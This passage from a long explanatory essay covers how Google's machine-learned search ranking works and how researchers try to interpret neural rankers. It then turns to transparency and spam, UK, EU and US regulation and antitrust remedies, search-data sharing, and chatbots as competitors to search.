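Engineers can also isolate a model they can't explain. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search*, Nikola Todorovic said that SafeSearch, which filters explicit results, was one of the first places Google could use AI models. Separate image and video classifiers each produced a signal, such as how explicit a picture was, so engineers could fix a faulty classifier without affecting the rest of the ranking.

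The counterargument is that machine learning makes results more relevant. Google's Greg Corrado said that turning off RankBrain would hurt users as much as "forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia", according to Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015). Pandu Nayak later testified that losing all of Wikipedia would lower Google's quality score, IS, by about half a point. If Corrado had the same measure in mind, and half of Wikipedia is worth half as much, RankBrain added about a quarter of a point. Both assumptions are shaky, but this is the nearest thing to a public figure for RankBrain's benefit.

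Microsoft relied on machine learning for ranking more than Google did. In January 2019, two members of its Bing team guessed that machine learning made up more than 90% of Bing's core ranking, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019). A large search engine can evidently run that way, even if it is harder to debug.

Google has also tried to make its learned signals more transparent. Kim described a system called eDeepRank that is meant to break signals from language models into components, although he didn't know the details. Nayak said that combining such components with traditional signals worked better, which suggests that engineers don't always have to give up relevance to gain transparency. But Google hasn't published how much of DeepRank's output the components account for.

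All of this concerns what Google's own engineers can see. The shop owner still cannot see a threshold that an engineer can look up in a minute.

### Changing a page to see what happens

Researchers who can run a ranker themselves have several ways to explain its scores. The simplest is perturbation, which means changing the page slightly and scoring it again. Suppose a model gives these scores to four versions of a page for the query "bicycle repair":

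| Version of the page | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7.0 |
| Without "fix" | 4.0 |
| Without "bikes" | 3.0 |
| Without either word | 2.5 |

Removing "fix" lowers the score by 3 points and removing "bikes" lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by only 4.5, because each word adds more when the other is present.

A surrogate is a simple model that researchers fit to the scores of a complicated one. Here, the best-fitting surrogate that gives each word a fixed number of points starts from a base of about 1.9 and adds 1.75 for "fix" and 2.75 for "bikes". It is easy to read, but it is wrong by about 0.6 on every version because it can't represent how one word's effect depends on the other. If a competing page scores within 0.6 of this one, the surrogate may put the two in the wrong order.

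Perturbation also explains a page's score rather than its position. The shop's page may drop to ninth place with the same score because six other pages improved.

### Does a neural ranker follow the old rules?

Researchers can also test a model against axioms, which are rules that a sensible ranking function should obey. One axiom, which BM25 satisfies by design, is that if two pages are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word should score higher.

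Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, tested it on TAS-B, one of the dual encoders described earlier. They added a query word to the end of a text a number of times, then once more, using the filler word "a" to keep the lengths equal. The extra copy lowered the score in about 8% of cases when one copy had already been added, and in 39% when ten had.

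That makes TAS-B less predictable than BM25, but not necessarily worse. A person might also rate a page lower if it ended with the same word eleven times. Van Marken and Petcu point out that such texts are unnatural and probably unlike anything in the model's training data, so the 39% is weak evidence about ordinary pages.

### Looking inside a ranker

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, examined the internals of a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They concentrated on its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much information each token takes from the others. Their method, path patching, works roughly like this:

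1. Run the model on a query and a page, and record the output of every part.
2. Add one relevant word to the page and run the model again.
3. Go back to the original page, but replace one head's output with its output from the second run.
4. Hold the other parts fixed and see how far the score moves towards the second run's score.

If the score moves a long way, that head carries information about the extra word.

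Lu and colleagues found 13 heads that match words in the query with the same or similar words on the page. In most of these heads, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, as in BM25, and the length of the page also matters. Four heads near the end of the network then combine the matches and weight common and rare words differently. Disabling the 13 heads cut the average score of one set of test pages from 5.1 to −4.4.

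The model also stores how rare each word is, mostly in a single pattern within its table of word embeddings. By editing the value for "computer", for example, the researchers could raise or lower the score of a text that repeated the word, though the effect reversed at some settings. Such edits are a first step towards the kind of repair that Google's engineers can make to a hand-specified signal.

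To check their account, the researchers built a surrogate from these parts and compared its scores with the cross-encoder's on 12 collections. The typical correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. A correlation of 0.84 means the surrogate accounts for about 70% of the variation in scores. The other 30% could easily determine which of two similar pages ranks higher.

The surrogate's ranking was less impressive than its scores. Lu and colleagues report that it reached 88% of the cross-encoder's NDCG, but by the same calculation a surrogate given random numbers reached 69%. Each list had only ten pages, all of which BM25 had already selected, so even a poor order scored fairly well. BM25 alone did slightly better than the cross-encoder.

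The researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete because a linear surrogate can't capture everything a neural network does, they didn't study some parts of the model, and the model may also use knowledge of the world from pre-training. The surrogate's inputs come from inside the cross-encoder, so a site owner couldn't calculate them.

Small choices in these experiments can change the explanation. An earlier study had traced TAS-B's counting of query words to four of the model's 72 attention heads. When van Marken and Petcu repeated the work, they found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After correcting this, they identified only three of the four heads.

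Other researchers are checking and extending the method. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) applies it to other languages and to the effect of a document's length, and *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such experiments. Most of this work is still on small models, and a much larger one at Google may not work the same way.

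### Can a language model explain its own ranking?

Some rankers built on language models write out their reasoning, but this may not give site owners the explanation they want, because the stated reason can be plausible without being the real one.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested whether language models accurately explain their decisions in general. It asked models for the three factors that most influenced their output, then changed those factors and others to measure their effects. The order a model gave agreed only partly with the measured effects, and the three factors it listed were not reliably the three strongest. A model could also give the same explanation every time while depending more on something else, so a consistent explanation isn't necessarily accurate.

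Language models also rank differently from one another. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, gave three of them the same 345 sets of eight news articles and compared their rankings with BM25's. The model closest to BM25 put about 20 of the 28 possible pairs of articles in the same order as BM25 did, and the furthest about 17. A random order would match 14 on average. One model tended to choose articles that repeated each other, while another chose a more varied set as the selection grew.

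In a second test with 123 search queries, a cross-encoder and a GPT model both ranked passages well. About 69% of the cross-encoder's top three passages were relevant, compared with 74% of the GPT model's. Yet the two models typically shared only about one of their top three passages.

If a search engine replaces one good model with another, many pages, possibly including the bicycle shop's, may move up or down in the results even though the pages haven't changed and neither model is clearly wrong. The true explanation would then be that the search engine changed its model, which gives the shop's owner nothing to fix.

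### What can outsiders learn about Google?

Arat and Sefer's test works on any ranker that can be given a fixed set of documents, including commercial models whose internals are hidden. Outsiders can't give Google's search engine a fixed set, so their only option is to audit it by sending queries or recording what users see.

Audits work best when researchers can vary one thing and hold the rest constant. Hannak and colleagues could compare results for different locations and accounts, and Grossman and colleagues could change a query's punctuation. These studies are good evidence about what Google shows to whom. But no auditor can change one page while keeping Google's index and every competing page the same. A site owner can edit a page and wait for Google to crawl it again, but by then competitors may have edited theirs, or Google may have changed how it ranks pages.

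Guessing the cause from a few results can therefore go wrong. In MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves*, Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search for nearly 20 years, noted that Google had given only two or three examples of RankBrain at work. He inferred from them that it mostly translated unusual queries into common ones and did little to judge which pages were best. Nayak's testimony in 2023 showed that RankBrain also scores pages.

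Even Google's representatives may not know why a page ranks where it does. John Mueller, who advises site owners for the company, said in 2021 that Google used machine learning heavily to combine some signals and much less for others. Asked how it set the weights of particular signals, he replied, "I honestly don't know." In *More On How Google Uses Machine Learning In Google Search* (Schwartz, 2021), he also warns that a model trained on clicks might learn to favour "click-baity" titles, although Google was already training RankBrain partly on clicks.

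In May 2024, internal documentation for one of Google's programming interfaces became public by accident. It listed more than 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store about pages, websites, links and clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned people not to draw conclusions from outdated or incomplete information.

The leak revealed the kinds of data Google had set up its systems to store. Some attributes counted "good" and "bad" clicks, and others referred to data from the Chrome browser, although Google's representatives had long played down the use of either in ranking. Other evidence supports both points. Nayak had described Navboost in court the year before, and a popularity signal that uses Chrome data appears in the notes of Kim's call.

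But the existence of an attribute doesn't show that the ranking function uses it, let alone how much it counts. Kim said that the leaked documents named some components of the ranking system without giving the curves and thresholds. For a model such as DeepRank, even a full list of parameters would explain very little.

Published formulas go out of date too. Brin and Page described PageRank in 1998 as a score that flows through links from every page on the web. The notes of Kim's call describe it as a measure of a page's distance from a known good source, so someone who relied on the 1998 formula would be explaining an older version of Google.

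### Does secrecy keep out spam?

Google publicly defends its secrecy by arguing that disclosure would help people manipulate the results. This is plausible for signals that are easy to fake. For example, a spammer who knew an engine's BM25 settings could repeat each query word about ten times and stop, since further copies add little to the page's score.

Still, spammers can learn a lot by trial and error. Kim recalled that content farms once paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. The farms didn't have Google's formula, but they became such a serious problem that Google set up a team to measure page quality. Affiliate sites were also doing well in the product-review searches that Bevendorff and colleagues collected. Secrecy doesn't prevent manipulation, though there might be more manipulation without it.

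Disclosure can also improve websites when the easiest way to satisfy a rule is to do what users want. In 2026, Google gave sites two months' notice before enforcing a policy against "back button hijacking", which stops people from returning to the previous page. A site that removes the trick to comply becomes better for its visitors.

A direct test would compare policies that Google explains in detail with similar ones that it only outlines, and measure how quickly manipulation follows each. The leak can't settle the question, because it didn't include thresholds and Google could have changed its systems afterwards.

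The risk of helping spammers also doesn't justify withholding information from everyone, because a regulator or an independent auditor could examine the ranking in confidence. Google has a commercial reason for secrecy too, since Kim was worried about rivals copying its curves, but confidential access would address most of that concern.

### What must Google explain in the UK?

On 17 June 2026, the CMA imposed rules on how Google ranks organic results, including those in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The rules take effect on 17 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

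Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must use objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has a commercial deal with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. It must also judge its own services by the same criteria as other companies' services, except for up to six months while it tests a new feature.

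Google must publish "sufficient information" about how it ranks results, and it must give advance notice of two kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Minimum notice | The regulator's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers can act to avoid or reduce its effect | 30 business days | The policy on back button hijacking; a change to SafeSearch's default setting |
| It may shift rankings significantly, and Google can explain it | 15 business days | The introduction of BERT; an update to how Google's Discover feed surfaces local content |

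The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives these examples and the reasons for the decision. The regulator had first proposed 30 business days for all such changes. It largely accepted Google's argument that publishers can't do anything specific about a change like BERT, and that a long delay would therefore hold back improvements for users without helping anyone.

The CMA requires so little of an explanation that Google could give one even for BERT. Google would have to say what is changing and why. For BERT, it could say that a new model takes account of the words around each word to handle longer and more conversational queries. That is true and useful, but the bicycle shop still wouldn't know why its page fell to ninth.

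The definitions also leave out changes that shift rankings a great deal but that publishers can't respond to and Google can't explain, so the rules require no advance notice of them. This may rarely matter in practice, because Google can probably say something general about almost any new model. Still, the rules create an odd incentive, since a company owes less notice when it understands a change less well.

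Google may withhold information that could lead to manipulation or significantly harm its legitimate business interests, and it doesn't have to announce minor everyday improvements. A series of small changes could therefore substantially change a site's ranking without notice.

The complaints process treats decisions by people differently from decisions by models. If Google's staff penalise a site by hand, the owner can ask them to reconsider, and the CMA expects a reply within 14 business days. A publisher that Google has manually removed from its index can also use alternative dispute resolution. The owner of a site that drops because of a new model has no equivalent right. They can report harm to a market, but can't complain only that a competitor now ranks higher. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about the same change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the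 CMA.

The CMA had also proposed an independent audit of Google's ranking processes before the rules took effect. Google called this unnecessary, and the CMA decided to begin with Google's own implementation plan and regular compliance reports instead. Google will supply the main evidence that its ranking is objective until the CMA demands information or commissions an expert review, which it can still do.

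### What does EU law add?

The European Union's Digital Services Act relies more on outside scrutiny. It places extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing as such engines in April 2023.

The Act requires online platforms to state in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems (the software that selects or orders what people see) and why those parameters matter. It treats search engines as a separate category from platforms, so it is debatable how fully this duty covers them. The largest search engines must still offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling users. That would help someone worried about personalisation, but a ranking without profiling can be just as hard to explain.

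These companies must also assess, at least once a year, whether their services and algorithms create serious risks, such as risks to elections, public health or fundamental rights. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. The UK rules mainly protect publishers from unfair or sudden changes. This part of the EU law also covers harm to people who search, such as harm from false health information near the top of the page.

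Regulators can order a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. For a learned model, the explanation of testing may be the most useful. Google can't say what each parameter of DeepRank means, but it can show how results change when it switches DeepRank off, and which kinds of query get worse results.

Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data if they are studying the kinds of risk the Act lists. They could in principle request the results of Google's own experiments, although Google can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security. A researcher could use this procedure to study whether a learned system moves unreliable health pages up the rankings, but the bicycle shop's owner couldn't use it to find out what happened to one page.

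## Does learned ranking concentrate power over information?

Regulators want Google to explain its ranking because one company decides the order of most search results in many countries. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum raised this concern before Google became dominant. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), they argued that most people are unlikely to find a page if search engines leave it out or rank it very low. They expected engines to favour sites that were already popular or wealthy, both by design and by accident.

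Introna and Nissenbaum also doubted that competition would solve the problem, because people who search can't see the pages an engine left out and may be content with a narrow list. They wanted engines to disclose their ranking rules and governments to support search tools with wider coverage.

A search engine has power over information whenever many people rely on it and few look past the first results, whether or not it uses machine learning. But machine learning could change how large that power grows, who is accountable for its use, and how freely the engine's owner can use it.

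### Three arguments about learning

A search engine with more users collects more clicks, which it can use to train a better ranking function, which attracts more users. A newcomer can't copy years of clicks the way it can copy BM25 from a paper. The usual counterargument is that each extra click improves the ranking less than the one before, and that language models can learn much of the same information from ordinary text.

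A second argument is that a company can shift responsibility onto a model. When a neural network pushes a site down, the company can say that nobody chose the result, whereas an engineer who sets a threshold that does the same has made a decision and can defend it.

Companies could disclaim responsibility for their rankings before they had neural networks. In 2004, when an antisemitic website appeared at the top of the results for "Jew", Google said its employees' beliefs had no effect on the ranking, although its engineers had written most of the formulas. With a learned model, the company still chooses the training data and decides whether to launch. Google also tests changes on thousands of queries before launching them, so it can see which results move. A regulator can hold it responsible for those results without knowing what any parameter means.

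The third argument, against concentration, is that the owner has less discretion if users' clicks set the order. This is partly true, since an executive who wanted to demote a critic's website couldn't do it by finding the right parameter in DeepRank. But the executive could ask for a hand-written rule to be applied after DeepRank. Google also writes the raters' guide, chooses the measure of success and decides how much of the page its own services get.

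Clicks are also a poor check on the owner because people can only click on results that the engine showed them, and the largest group of searchers has the most influence on the ranking, as with the two meanings of "mercury". Learning from clicks may therefore favour popular sites, as Introna and Nissenbaum feared, even if nobody at the company intends it.

### How much is extra data worth?

The court figures given earlier imply that Google collects user data about 16 times as fast as Bing. Whether that matters depends on how common a query is. If 20% of users click a page when they see it, an engine that has shown the page n times will estimate this rate with a typical error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / n).

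| Query | Times shown, larger engine | Typical error | Times shown, smaller engine | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 160,000 | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 0.4 points |
| Rare | 160 | 3.2 points | 10 | 12.6 points |

Both engines can easily distinguish this page from one that 35% of users click on the common query, but only the larger engine can do so on the rare query. Scale therefore helps mainly on rare queries. This advantage is smaller than in the table if a model can learn from similar queries, as RankBrain does.

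### What did the court find?

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google broke the law through exclusive agreements that made it the default search engine on devices from companies such as Apple and Samsung, not by learning from its users or ranking pages unfairly. It paid $26.3 billion for default placements in 2021, and about half of US searches went through them.

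The data argument was central to the ruling. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised it in a later opinion, the agreements let Google see far more queries than any rival, the queries helped it improve its results, and better results brought more users and more money. In 2024, the court found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. It also cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct queries, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. These percentages overstate Bing's disadvantage for a typical search, because most of those distinct queries are rare.

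Google's own research gave the court more direct evidence of the company's power. In 2020, Google studied the effect of worse search results and concluded that it wouldn't lose search revenue even if quality fell significantly. It could therefore favour some pages over others without losing that revenue.

The court also found that language models had not yet made user data obsolete. Its findings are stronger evidence than Nayak's or Lehman's testimony alone, because the judge heard both sides. But the court did not state how much of Google's lead in quality comes from data, and dropping the oldest clicks from Navboost made no meaningful difference.

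### Did Google's engineers expect clicks to matter less?

Grushetsky's *thought for the holidays* (2019), a trial exhibit, contains a discussion among Google's ranking engineers that began on 26 December 2018. Eric Lehman predicted there that a deep learning system would soon "clearly outperform" the relevance algorithms Google had built over 20 years. He thought this was almost certain within five years and possible within six months.

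The email was prompted by BERT, which within weeks had replaced nearly all the earlier work of the team that answers questions directly on the results page. Lehman called it a "startling conclusion" that huge amounts of user feedback could be "largely replaced by unsupervised learning from raw text". If so, a competitor without Google's click data might catch up. He named Microsoft, Baidu, Yandex, Amazon and Apple as possible challengers, or "even a startup". In translation, a small startup had already beaten Google's new system on benchmarks.

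Lehman limited his prediction to relevance, meaning whether a page and a query are about the same thing, and said there was a lot more to web ranking. He also noted that Google relied on "memorization systems" that contained a great deal of knowledge about language and the world and were much larger than any machine-learning model of the time.

One colleague agreed strongly and thought six months was the better guess. But the same thread contains evidence for the value of clicks. According to another passage in the replies, Navboost alone probably improved click-based measures more than the rest of the ranking combined. Engineers on other teams used to resent it for "stealing wins".

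Lehman was right that ranking was becoming less dependent on user data. RankEmbed later needed far less data than earlier models, and in the Baidu experiments a language model's labels worked better than clicks for rare queries, where a large engine's advantage should be greatest. However, Baidu's public click data is only a small part of what a large engine collects, and Google's newer models still used clicks in 2023.

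Even if text replaces clicks as training data, power may not spread to many more companies. Anyone can read the public web, but only a few companies can afford to crawl all of it and train the largest models on it. Most of the challengers on Lehman's list were already very large companies.

### What happens when people are paid to use Bing?

If Google's share depended mainly on better results, closing the gap in data should win rivals many users. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues tested what keeps people on Google in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment with desktop users in the United States. They randomly assigned people to different treatments:

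- Some Google users had to choose actively between search engines. This raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points.
- Others got an offer of payment to use Bing for two weeks. Of those who accepted, 33% preferred to keep using it afterwards, and people's opinion of its quality rose.
- For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing. Many people never changed it back.

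The first result suggests that most people stay on Google for reasons other than the effort of switching. Many seem to underrate Bing because they haven't tried it, and many don't think about which engine they are using. Allcott and colleagues put these effects into a statistical model of how people choose. It predicts that correct beliefs, full attention and effortless switching would together raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points and be worth about $6 a year to each user.

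The team then used Bing's search records to estimate how Bing's results improve as it gathers more clicks, and what would happen if it also had Google's click data. They concluded that sharing the data might have only a limited effect on market shares.

This doesn't contradict the court, because more data can improve Bing's results without persuading many people to try them. But the estimate applies to Bing, which already has a lot of click data, and the returns should be larger for an engine with hardly any. The estimate also assumes that Bing would use the new data much as it uses its own. The experiment is stronger evidence about habits and beliefs, which the researchers changed directly, than about data sharing, which they had to simulate.

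### What must Google share in the United States?

Mehta announced the remedies on 2 September 2025 and explained the final judgment in an opinion on 5 December. Google must give qualifying rivals two kinds of data.

The first comes from Google's index of the web. For each page, rivals get an identifier, the address, the dates when Google first saw it and last crawled it, a spam score, and a marker for the type of device. This helps a rival decide which pages to crawl. The data doesn't include Google's measures of a page's quality or popularity, so the rival must still work out how good each page is.

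The second is data about users. It includes the records used for RankEmbed, which finds pages by comparing embeddings, and for Glue, a log related to Navboost that covers everything on the results page. Glue records the words of a query, the searcher's location and device, the results Google showed, and what the searcher clicked or hovered over. Rivals get these records but not the models Google built from them.

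The judgment lasts six years. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular privacy audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia added a yearly check because a company might abandon its plans and keep the data. Companies may not sell or share the datasets without permission from the court or a technical committee that helps enforce the judgment. The court warned that even with privacy safeguards, the data will probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals.

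Google must also supply these rivals with some of its search results and text advertisements, which the court called a "bridge" for companies still building their own engines. This may help a newcomer sooner than the raw data will, but a company that shows Google's results adds little variety to what people see.

The court refused the enforcers' most drastic requests. Google keeps its Chrome browser, doesn't have to show users a screen for choosing a search engine, and may still pay to be the default. But it can't make those deals exclusive, and they can last only a year. The court also refused to make Google share its advertising data, because it saw too little evidence that this would increase competition.

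Companies that make chatbots can qualify too. The court said the remedies were partly meant to ensure that Google's dominance in search "does not carry over into the GenAI space". It named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI, two of which are large companies, as businesses that should have no trouble requalifying each year.

### Where does the case stand?

Both sides have appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but also bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that without a ban on paying for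 default status, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the gains from its past conduct.

The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives the enforcers some support on this point, since many people kept whichever default they had. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

The parties also disagree about how to carry out the judgment. Google has told the trial court that the enforcers are demanding measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

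### What does the European Union forbid?

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. These duties apply even if no court has found that the company broke competition law. Google Search has had to comply since March 2024.

One duty prohibits gatekeepers from self-preferencing, or ranking their own services above similar services from others. In March 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Google was doing this, and in July 2026 it confirmed that view and fined Google €460 million. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions, or more eye-catching pictures and filters. The remaining €430 million of the €890 million total was for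 restrictions in Google's app store. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) adds maps, translation and games to the list of favoured services.

These findings are about power over the results page, and little of that power seems to come from machine learning. A company can put its own hotel listings in a large box at the top without using a neural network, and even a perfectly neutral ranking function can't make up for a biased layout.

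Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties, and has begun testing changes. The Commission was still discussing how the decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode. That question will be harder to settle than where a box should appear, because a written answer can favour a service by mentioning it first. The UK's fair ranking rules will also cover Google's own services.

### What search data must Google share in Europe?

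The Act also requires Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but almost nobody bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) uses the Commission's reasoning to explain why. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data was also about four and a half months old, on average, when buyers received it.

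The dataset had around 30 billion rows each quarter, but Google's filter removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries. A rival would learn a lot about popular searches, for which it probably already had enough clicks, but almost nothing about the rare ones, for which it needed more data.

In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to use a different method, which the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes in three main steps. Google removes names, exact times and anything that links one person's searches together. It drops queries that are very long or contain rare terms such as full names and street addresses. It then makes details such as location less precise, so that each person belongs to a group of at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language.

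The threshold of 1,000 applies to groups of users, while the threshold of 30 applies to the wording of a query, so the higher number isn't necessarily stricter. Suppose only one person in Ghent searches for "bicycle repair open late on sunday". Google's old filter would remove the query because fewer than 30 people had typed it. The new method could keep it because its words are common and many people in the area use the same kind of device and language.

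The European and American orders differ in other ways too:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get the data | Companies with a plan to compete that meet security standards | Search services with 50,000 monthly EU users, and either two years in business or, if newer, over €50 million in investment |
| Checks | Yearly recertification and regular audits | An audit before access, another within six months, then yearly |
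| Permitted use | Search, search text advertisements and AI products that answer questions | Improving search, but not training general-purpose AI models |
| Duration | Six years | Up to five years for each company |
| Google's results | Google must supply some to rivals | Not included |

The new method still carries some risk to privacy. In May, Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked the Commission to monitor closely how its proposed measures work in practice. She also noted that the measures protect the people who search, not the people they search for. If someone looks up a neighbour, data protection law still applies to the neighbour's name.

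Google has challenged the order in court. It objects that it would have to share private searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). Google has also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the order is suspended, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

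Companies that receive the data will have to pay Google's costs of sharing it, plus a reasonable return. Google reports those costs itself. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, asks who will check Google's figures for its costs and for what its filters remove. The concern is reasonable, because Google's last filter technically complied but left rivals with almost no useful data.

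### Would a choice screen help?

In January 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed requiring choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine, on Android phones and in Chrome. It published a revised proposal in September. On 26 October, it published responses from Google, Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and others, which it was still analysing, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026).

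The existing evidence suggests that one such screen would change little. When Allcott and colleagues made people choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by about one percentage point. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) states that five years of choice screens in Europe produced no significant shift in market share, although the plaintiffs were asking for choice screens themselves.

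People can't choose well between engines they have never used. In the experiment, getting people to spend two weeks with Bing had the larger effect, so a choice screen might work better if it appeared more than once or encouraged people to try an alternative. Either change would be more of a nuisance for the many people who are happy with Google.

### Do chatbots weaken Google's power or move it?

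Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots questions, including some they would once have typed into a search engine. In May 2025, Apple's Eddy Cue testified that searches in its Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time in more than 20 years. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both can be true if people also search outside Safari, such as through Google's app.

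Chatbots have given Google its most serious competition in years. In its December 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called them a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines, but noted that each still had uses the other lacked. The European Commission still puts Google's share of search in Europe above 90%. That figure covers only search engines, so it could stay high even if many questions moved to chatbots.

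But a chatbot usually has to search the web for current information, and someone has to rank the pages it finds. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI was still years away from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. In 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results, and Google refused. A company can therefore take users from Google and still depend on another company's index and ranking.

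People who use a chatbot may thus have two gatekeepers. The search system selects which pages the model receives, and the model selects what to repeat from them. Someone with a list of links can scroll down or open the second page of results, but a chatbot user sees only the sources that the answer cites. If it cites none, the user has no sources to check.

Competition between several chatbots would still be better than one dominant search engine in some respects. Different systems draw on different pages, so a site that one leaves out may appear in another. In the audit by Grossman and colleagues, even Google's AI Overviews and Gemini shared few sources. However, a person who asks only one chatbot doesn't benefit from that variety, and defaults may determine which one they ask. Google and Apple agreed in January 2026 to base Apple's next AI models on Gemini.

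A small company can now download a capable language model for free, which makes one part of a rival search service much easier to build. The company still needs a large index of the web, a way to rank it, and people willing to try the service. The American and European orders can help with the ranking, and the American one also provides some initial results, but neither gives a new service any users.
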